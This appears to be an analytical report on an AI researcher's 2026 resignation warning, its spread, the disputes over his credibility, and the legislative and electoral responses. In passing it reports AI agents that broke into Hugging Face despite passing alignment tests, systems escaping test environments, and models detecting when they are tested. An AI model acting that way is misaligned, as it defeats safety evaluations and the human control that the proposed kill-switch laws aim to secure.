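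Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon and published his warning two days earlier, after the same break-ins and to the same public, yet Coxon's post became the international story. Newton, whose newsletter had described the AI safety argument as "a bit tedious" in 2024, had just written a column urging readers to take OpenAI's warnings seriously. He thinks AI companies are poor messengers because people can suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking regulatory capture. Newton discloses that he is engaged to an Anthropic employee, but this view is unflattering to the industry.

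Coxon was harder to suspect of any of these because he had left Anthropic and, he told Axios, had given up shares due to vest two months later. His critics doubted his independence for other reasons. He also wrote more plainly than Pachocki, who worried that no one was "prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence". Pachocki's wording may be more careful, but people are less likely to repeat it in conversation.

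Nolan thinks this resignation differed from earlier ones because colleagues still at Anthropic supported Coxon. Their support surely helped, since Anthropic could not easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee when its own head of alignment science had just confirmed his claim. But Hubinger and Marks posted after the thread had begun to spread, and perhaps because it had. Their support therefore explains the serious news coverage better than the thread's initial popularity.

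Coxon planned part of the thread's success. According to Kleine Zeitung, he drafted it in advance, revised it several times with a friend, and asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo shared it with his roughly 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Coxon had hoped the post would go "a bit viral" but did not expect the attention it drew.

The rest may be chance, because small differences in how often people share a post can produce large differences in its audience. Suppose 50,000 people see a post first, and every 100 readers bring in another 90, who bring in others at the same rate. The total audience will be 50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 500,000. If every 100 readers bring in 99, it will be 50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 5 million. In this hypothetical case, raising the sharing rate by a tenth multiplies the audience by ten. Coxon's warning could therefore have drawn hundreds of times as much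 attention as Sharma's without being that much more convincing.

Coxon's warning most likely spread because the summer's incidents had prepared an audience for one, and because he worded it plainly and had quit his job. Mehlman (2026), in *Six-Chart Sunday*, likewise observes that Coxon was neither the first to warn of disaster nor the most prominent. Advocates who copy his wording may not repeat his success, since it probably also depended on incidents outside their control.

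### Did people change their minds?

Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans the same question in August and September 2026, before and after the post. The share who thought AI had a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,000 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

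The rise of three points is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance in who answered. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point change to be distinguished from chance, and more if the pollsters weighted the answers heavily. With samples of 1,000, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so it does not prove that opinion stood still either.

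Even a real rise of seven points would be small beside the increase in attention, and the post would be only one cause of the rise, alongside the break-ins and OpenAI's announcements. The question is also broad, since people can think AI harms society because of jobs, deception or electricity bills without having thought about extinction.

Many Americans already believed AI could cause a catastrophe before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The day after Coxon posted, Sanders cited a recent poll in favour of banning superintelligence, and its respondents had presumably answered before they had heard of Coxon.

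Taken literally, these polls are hard to reconcile. More than half of Americans thought in 2025 that AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 36% thought ten months later that it had a negative effect on society. People may have been answering about the distant future in one poll and the present in the other, or the polls may have offered different answers to choose from. Either way, wording can change the result by far more than the three-point difference between August and September. A September poll about extinction could therefore show a change since 2025 only if it repeated the 2025 question word for word. Pew has done this for years with its question about concern and excitement, which gave the same result in June 2026 as in August 2023.

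Many people, then, probably had already heard that AI might kill everyone but learned from Coxon that the people building it thought so too. Anyone who followed the field already knew that. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or at 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

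Saying that AI will probably destroy humanity also commits a person to very little. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles, a blog, suggests that many people read the September warnings and went back to their chatbot within the hour. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible and fits agenda-setting research, which finds that news influences which topics people think about more readily than it changes their opinions.

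### How long the attention lasted

Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. That is about 51 times as many, but hardly anyone normally searches for that phrase, so the September total may still have been small. Searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools also rose more than fivefold. Nibble, a learning app, compiled a report on these searches and has some interest in the public feeling unprepared.

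The figures compare whole months, so they can't show whether interest lasted three days or three weeks. In the experiments by King and colleagues, the extra discussion that articles prompted had disappeared by the sixth day. Views of Coxon's post followed a similar pattern. Interest in the wider subject lasted longer because new events kept reviving it, including the departures at DeepMind, Amodei's essay, and further disclosures about agents.

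There is much less evidence about public attention from October to December. Nobody appears to have published a count of searches or news articles that runs from before the post to the end of the year, so any claim about how quickly the public lost interest is partly a guess. Campaigners had not lost interest. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. But the center would have campaigned whether or not the public was listening, so its activity is a poor measure of public attention.

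Investors were evidently not deterred. The day after that statement, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, a record. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion it had reportedly sought in September. There is no evidence that Coxon's warning contributed to the difference. Many other things affect share prices, and many investors may have seen a technology powerful enough to worry its makers as a good investment.

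## The dispute over Coxon's credibility

Within a day of Jacob Coxon's post, critics were asking who was behind it. Their objections concern whether he believes what he wrote, whether he is independent of people who might gain from it, and whether he is right about the danger. These questions are separate, because a sincere person can be part of an organised campaign, and a warning can be true even if somebody paid to spread it.

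### His job and his time at Anthropic

Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had spent four months there. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, said five months at most. Townhall (2026), also conservative, said less than two months and cited a writer who had dated a photograph of Coxon at a conference to 8 July. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had heard estimates between six weeks and three months, according to Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French translation of his podcast remarks. Nobody seems to have published an employment record, which would settle the matter.

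A newcomer knows little about how a company's leaders make decisions, so the objection somewhat weakens Coxon's verdict on Anthropic. It does much less to weaken his claim about what AI developers believe, because he had already spent about three years at OpenAI. Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. In *Follow the Power*, Amuse on X sides with Sacks on almost everything else but calls this an allegation and declines to rely on it.

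The Daily Wire wrongly wrote that Coxon had no impressive technical background. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reports that he won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. But he trained models rather than studying how to control them. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, his former colleague Will DePue said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else then trained it how to behave. DePue remembered him as a "normal researcher". A friend had once urged Coxon to give up pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he carried on.

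Coxon's work therefore gives him little special authority on whether people could control a superintelligence. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 had a similar weakness, since they knew how to make altered bacteria but not whether those bacteria could start an epidemic. However, Coxon's job had not depended on people fearing AI, as critics often say safety researchers' jobs do.

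### The scholarship and the first people to share the post

In 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. Critics treated the scholarship as a sign that the AI safety movement had groomed him. But he had already come across the movement's concerns years earlier, at school, through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. After receiving the scholarship, he went to work at OpenAI building more capable models, which the movement would be unlikely to want from someone it had recruited.

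The Daily Wire also called Coxon a former political operative because of his connection with Newspeak House in London. The *Journal* describes it as a place where young people lived together and held events about technology and politics. Coxon knew people there who wanted to remake the British government, but that does not mean he had worked as a campaigner.

More of the suspicion concerned the first 15 minutes after he posted. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, found that the first three people to share the post with comments all worked for groups that want stricter AI laws. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person, who shared it about 27 minutes after it went up, worked at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

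The three groups also share a funder. *Follow the Power* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $4.6 million in grants for them or their affiliates in 2024 and 2025. Much of the fund's money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. Thayer saw the start of a "very sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk used the term "psy op" in reply to him. It is hard to say how seriously Musk meant it, because he owns a rival AI company and within days he supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace.

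Coxon had asked about ten people to share the post, which is probably enough to explain how quickly it spread among people who knew each other. How fast they shared it is not evidence of whether he was sincere, because these advocates would have shared a genuine resignation just as fast as a staged one. It does show that he had organised allies from the start and was not quite the lone employee some readers imagined.

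The money is harder to interpret. Tallinn would profit if Anthropic did well, but Encode AI had co-sponsored a California bill that would have made Anthropic liable for disasters, and some of the campaigners want to stop frontier development altogether. An investor interested only in his shares would hardly fund them. Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to steer a company that seemed more careful than OpenAI. No document shows either of them directing anyone to post, and *Follow the Power* concedes this about Tallinn.

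### No secret to reveal

Many journalists called Coxon a whistleblower, and critics then asked what he had disclosed. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no emails, no screenshots and no example of a leader ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the resulting fear to produce bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company.

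Coxon himself rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what AI researchers tell each other in private. Unlike the former OpenAI employees who leaked their exit agreements, he didn't identify a specific problem for his former company to fix.

A more serious problem is that he seemed to say different things about Anthropic. His post said that neither company was acting responsibly, but the next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." The statements are consistent if he thinks racing towards self-improving AI is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. But many readers of the post must have assumed that he had watched Anthropic do something wrong.

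Forlini still saw some value in the post. A researcher who knows that colleagues will not demand documents may find it easier to speak up, and she thought the public needed to hear from credible people inside the companies. But she thought Coxon might already have achieved some change if he had been more specific. He did offer a few observations that outsiders could investigate. For instance, he told Axios that it was now "just a daily fact" that models detect when people are testing them, which would make safety tests less trustworthy.

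### Who arranged the publicity

*The Wall Street Journal* published its story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September, and Coxon's thread followed at 8:04. Sacks concluded that somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance and that it had published slightly too early. He is almost certainly right about the briefing, since the *Journal* had interviewed Coxon. But people often give one newspaper a story before announcing it themselves, which takes only an email to a reporter. Sacks wanted to ask Coxon on his podcast who had put him in touch with the *Journal*. According to Sacks, Coxon cancelled that morning.

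On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all."

Coxon gave *The Washington Post* a narrower answer. He said that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, but acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. The blogger Althouse pointed out that his denial did not rule out working with individuals, or with organisations after the post was up. The *Post* reported that there was "little evidence" for the accusation that he was a plant.

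On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires had a 9 September email in which the firm tried to arrange one, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Two people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. It also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares runs. According to Asianet Newsable, its clients have included Timnit Gebru, who has long criticised talk of extinction, so the firm does not work only for people who share Coxon's fears.

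If the email is genuine, it shows that the firm was seeking publicity for Coxon the day after his post. It does not show when Coxon and the firm first spoke, who was paying, or whether the firm had anything to do with the post or the *Journal* story. Coxon's answer to the *Post* could therefore be literally true. His answer on Fox is much harder to defend, because Baier had not limited his question to the time before the post, and the firm was apparently trying to book interviews for Coxon the day he answered. Coxon should not have said "not at all" even if the firm was not involved, because he had recruited ten people to spread his announcement.

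The most damaging detail, which comes from a single unnamed source, is that DEY. had booked Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement, according to Pirate Wires' own summary, reposted by SmokingJoe (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If so, the firm knew the announcement was coming. It might have learned this from Coxon, in which case his answer to the *Post* also looks doubtful, or from somebody at MIRI whom he had asked for advice. He told the *Journal* that he decided to leave on his own and then consulted friends and members of the AI safety community.

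Neither Coxon nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires before it published, and neither appears to have given a public explanation since, although Coxon was still giving interviews in November. He could have cleared up much of the matter by saying when he first contacted the firm and whether anyone paid it, but his silence does not prove that the report is true. The report damages his reputation for candour, which matters because his main evidence was his own account of private conversations, but nothing in it suggests that he invented his fears.

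### What colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who was still leading Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon 83 minutes after the post. His reply was more qualified than the headlines suggested. He thought present models posed little risk, and that the danger came from a superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning such a system. He confirmed what Coxon had said about developers' beliefs, but took a kinder view of the company. Samuel Marks said developers carry on despite their fears because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first.

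Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Senior scientists at OpenAI also backed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Agreement within Anthropic alone would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic has always presented itself as unusually worried about AI, which makes worried people more likely to apply for jobs there. Anthropic employees who thought Coxon was talking nonsense also had good reason to keep quiet that week.

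Some critics treated the support as a reason to distrust Coxon. The Daily Wire argued that if Anthropic's staff were all saying the same thing, the company was probably trying to frighten governments into regulating its rivals. Yet the article opened with the question of why a company about to sell shares would tell the public that its product might kill everyone. Regulatory capture is one possible answer, but a simpler one is that the employees meant what they said, as Hubinger presumably did in 2022, when his similar warnings drew little attention.

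### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. Giving up the shares supports his sincerity, and it left him without a direct interest in Anthropic's share price. The size of the sacrifice depends partly on his employment dates, which are disputed. If he worked there for less than two months, he was more than four months away from receiving any shares, so the reward he gave up was more distant.

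Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and has not said how many he has. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report, gives OpenAI's reported value in November as $1.25 trillion, so even a millionth of the company would be worth $1.25 million. At a Stanford event on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had not given up the shares. Coxon said, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Reich called one of his answers a dodge, and Coxon agreed. According to Pirate Wires, DEY. has advised the Stanford institute that hosted the event, but a publicist would not have scripted that exchange.

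After several days of ridicule, Coxon promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any. Like Dan Hendrycks's decision to give up his stake in a safety-testing company, the promise came only after critics complained, which weakens it as evidence of sincerity. The donation would also benefit the field where Coxon may look for his next job. He told AFP he planned to work for a nonprofit.

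Coxon's OpenAI shares are less reason to doubt his warning than Reich's questions implied. If governments slowed the leading labs, as Coxon asks, OpenAI would probably be worth less, so he was arguing against his own interest as a shareholder. This would not be true if strict rules mainly kept out OpenAI's competitors, as Sacks and his allies expect.

### The case for suspicion without a plot

The critics' strongest argument is about regulatory capture and does not depend on Coxon having lied. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier labs coordinate their pace and that governments bind any developer that refused to join. He also discussed a waiver from the antitrust laws that normally stop competitors from making such agreements. A reader who distrusts Anthropic can see this as a request for permission to form a cartel.

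Sacks said the "ultimate target" of the campaign was open source. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it cannot recall them or see what people do with them. A law that let companies release only models they could monitor and withdraw would therefore exclude open models without explicitly banning them. Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban, but as *Follow the Power* argues, the effect of his proposed standards matters more than his intentions. Fei-Fei Li had worried about a similar effect when she opposed California's SB 1047.

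Legislators should take this seriously when they write a law, but it is a poor reason to dismiss Coxon. Most of his defenders would reply that the fear came before the commercial opportunity. Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had made essentially the same claim at least four times since 2023, and Coxon told TIME that anybody could find it in the chief executives' public statements. The temporary ban on more capable models that he suggested in his thread would also hurt the leading labs first. If open models did become dangerous, nobody could recall them, which would be a reason for more caution.

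Whether Coxon is right depends on evidence about AI, so his critics made a stronger case when they asked for an argument than when they discussed his friends. The Daily Wire complained that he never explained how AI could go from hacking one website to destroying humanity. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence, had made a more careful objection in a 2010 essay about Yudkowsky's institute. He wrote that he could find no convincing argument that an advanced AI would very probably wipe out humanity unless its designers had proved it safe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his predictions and called forecasts of armageddon irresponsible.

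Coxon gave his fullest answer in November, when he told AFP that AI systems that build their successors could compress decades of research into months, and that this could produce "highly dangerous" systems by the end of 2027 if nobody understood how they worked. The break-ins of 2026 make it more plausible that such systems might escape control, but they don't establish that self-improvement would be that fast or that the resulting systems would be hostile. Hubinger agrees with Coxon, but his estimate of more than 10% is an informed guess about the same uncertainties. Unlike most such warnings, Coxon's includes a date, so people will be able to check at least part of it fairly soon.

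### Paid messages about AI

AI safety already had a lot of organised promotion, which critics overlooked when they called the publicity for Coxon unusual. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, started a programme in 2025 to pay people who make online videos and other material about AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and that, according to its application form, the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the creators mostly post about other subjects. Their videos do not always mention extinction, and some explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. A viewer may learn something true without realising that an advocacy group paid for the video.

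The industry spends money on politics too. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI employees quoted by the newsletter Obsolete say the fund does not represent the company. One said the fund held "entirely opposite views on certain issues" from OpenAI's policy team.

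| Promoter | What outsiders can find out | What they can't easily find out |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Which groups it recommends for grants, and the amounts | Whether funders influence what those groups say |
| Future of Life Institute's creator programme | The number of projects and the planned budget | Which videos it paid for, unless the creator says so |
| DEY. and Coxon | That the firm reportedly sought interviews for him | When the work began, who paid, and on what terms |
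| Leading the Future | Its donors and spending, from federal election filings | How closely its aims match those of its donors' companies |

The super PAC discloses the most about its donors because election law requires it to. The safety fund publishes its grants, so Thayer could trace them within a day. The arrangement with DEY. became public only because somebody leaked an email. Paid videos are the hardest to judge, because American advertising rules require creators to disclose payment for praising a product but don't clearly cover payment for promoting a political idea.

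People on each side also tend to judge the other side more strictly than their own, although both have paid for AI fellows in Congress. Rich people often spend money on causes that their companies have not endorsed, so it isn't safe to infer from Tallinn's grants that Anthropic was behind Coxon, or from Brockman's donations that OpenAI is behind Leading the Future. Anyone who accepts one inference should accept the other. An audience can fairly ask both sides to say who paid for a message before it spreads.

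## What governments did after the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning reached Congress when it already had several AI bills to consider and little time to vote on them. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House had only the week of 14 September before a break until after the November elections. None of the bills had become law by early December, and the main federal response was a voluntary accord with six companies.

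### Earlier attempts in Washington

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group, had spent about two years trying to persuade Congress directly. Its model bill would have created a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers. The group held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Its executive director estimated that an average staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so one meeting might take up all of that time.

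Congressional offices accepted the group's edits to draft bills three times, but a former employee admits that nobody really knows how much the group achieved. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The former employee partly blames donors, who feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue, and estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. The former employee also admits that the group hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise. These admissions are more credible than the complaint about donors, because the former employee was asking readers to fund more advocacy. The group had a finished proposal but very little public attention, the reverse of Coxon's position in 2026.

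AI safety became prominent in Washington months before Coxon resigned. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* links the issue's growing visibility that spring to the release of two powerful models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. Unlike California's SB 53, which requires no audit, the bill would have required frontier labs to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate and whether they followed their own rules.

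In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, this divided AI safety advocates. Supporters wanted to start building a federal system at once rather than lose time waiting for a friendlier Congress. Opponents pointed out that states could not strengthen their own laws during those years, and that Congress had so far given advocates nothing. House Democrats also did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections.

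### The bills in Congress

Most of the proposals that politicians discussed in September were older than Coxon's post of 8 September.

| Proposal | Made public | What it would do | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | July, after the June draft | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan is rewriting it |
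| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July | Require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 September, presented in full 23 September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist | Not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 9 September | Have a federal institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Not passed |
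| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Kennedy sought fast passage on 16 September | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Blocked |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

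Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to decide when to use the kill switch. He asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement might reach search engines and software for checking prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because a study could cause more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The alarm over Coxon's post may have encouraged Kennedy to try that week. Because any one senator can block a unanimous consent request, his failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

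Bernie Sanders's bill went furthest. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced systems before companies could deploy them. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that broke them. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary defined superintelligence as a system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition covers much more than systems far beyond human ability, and it might include what other people call artificial general intelligence.

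Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their test environments. He announced it five days before Coxon's post, so he could not have been responding to it. But by the time he presented the bill in full, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it under their own names. One of them, Swante Scholz of DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In 2024, all the then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Coxon may have made it easier for employees to speak openly, though more than 1,300 lab employees had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

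Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced their bill on AI agents the day after Coxon's post and gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. They had probably started work on the bill earlier.

### What the witnesses said

Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors in 2026. Closed briefings have no public transcript, so outsiders can't easily compare his advice and the members' questions with what the members did afterwards.

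Former lab employees testified publicly before the New York City Council on 5 October. Speaker Julie Menin had proposed a package of AI bills, and the council called all 51 members to a single hearing for the first time since 2022. Coxon testified voluntarily. The council seldom issues subpoenas, but it issued them to Daniel Kokotajlo and to Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June.

Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and this could end in extinction. This was his own forecast, unlike the central claim of his post. He also said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. An auditor with access to a company's records could investigate that claim.

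Kokotajlo warned that companies could easily believe they had made a model safe when they had not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, he said, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

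Turner said he had opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon from inside the company and sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed restrictions. Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives, but Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. Turner's account supports the view of researchers who think quiet persuasion often fails, though it is one employee's version of a single dispute about military use.

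It is unclear whether the hearing changed Menin's bills. Cambridge, Massachusetts, could regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 because the laboratories were in the city. New York has less control over companies that train their models elsewhere, but its council could subpoena former insiders and question the companies in public while Congress was in recess.

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

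On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The next day President Trump wrote that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax". Dario Amodei and other company heads had just called for slower development, and Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He evidently found it suspicious that they would argue against their own interests.

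Fifteen days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement. Each of these measures could be useful. An external auditor, for example, might notice a weakness that employees had missed or been afraid to report. But the accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, California can fine a large company under SB 53 for breaking its published safety rules.

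The accord reportedly began with Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Johnson, who opposed quick legislation. If so, it owed more to them than to any researcher. September's warnings probably gave them a reason to offer something, since doing nothing had become harder to defend. The warnings do not appear to have changed Trump's basic approach. In June he had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models, and in September he again accepted voluntary measures and rejected compulsory ones.

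Diplomacy also continued in a direction that governments had set before the warnings. The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in late September, but their leaders had already discussed AI safety in Beijing in May. Coxon had hoped countries would agree to a slowdown, and the dialogue is still far from such an agreement.

### What voters meant in November

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Advocates of AI regulation quickly cited the combined 56%. Two-thirds of voters also said AI would do society more harm than good.

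The exact wording of the poll question matters, but accounts paraphrase it differently. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) to "AI data centers", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, to "AI and data centers". With any of these wordings, a voter who feared extinction and a voter who disliked the noise from a nearby data centre could both have answered "major factor".

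Voters could also give the same answer about several subjects, and higher percentages did so for government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% chose AI data centres as the single most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible, because many voters can care about an issue even if few rank it first.

A survey of 1,000 American adults in August gives a better idea of the reasons. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, and the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the answers included:

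| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Some of the 13% may have been thinking of extinction, but one respondent the researchers quote wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe. The survey also took place before Coxon's post, so it can't show whether he changed anyone's reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise links voters' scepticism to the environment and resources.

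Electricity prices probably had some effect. Reason calls them voters' main worry about data centres. The August survey does not support that claim, but a voter angry about a power bill might have named the cost of living as their top concern when talking to a pollster. The evidence that fears about jobs had an effect is weaker. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres represented people's fear of AI replacing them at work, but he offered no figures.

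Voters also rejected data centres directly, siding with opponents on 40 of 41 local ballot measures. However, 21 of those 40 were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning rules or approval procedures, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Yet Democrats who featured the subject in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine *Reason* suggests that so many Republicans had turned against data centres that the advertisements no longer set Democrats apart.

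### What the campaign money bought

Political funds on both sides spent heavily. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

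Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives lower totals from election filings, with $44.4 million for the funds that favoured regulation and $27.9 million for their opponents. These totals include only independent campaign spending that the groups had reported by 6 November.

Win rates are a poor measure of which side had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In June it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost his primary. Money could not guarantee a result for either side, and many of the same Democrats would have won without it because Republicans were widely disliked that year.

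The elections still gave advocates two House members who understand AI legislation and have some reason to keep working on it after the public loses interest. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates.

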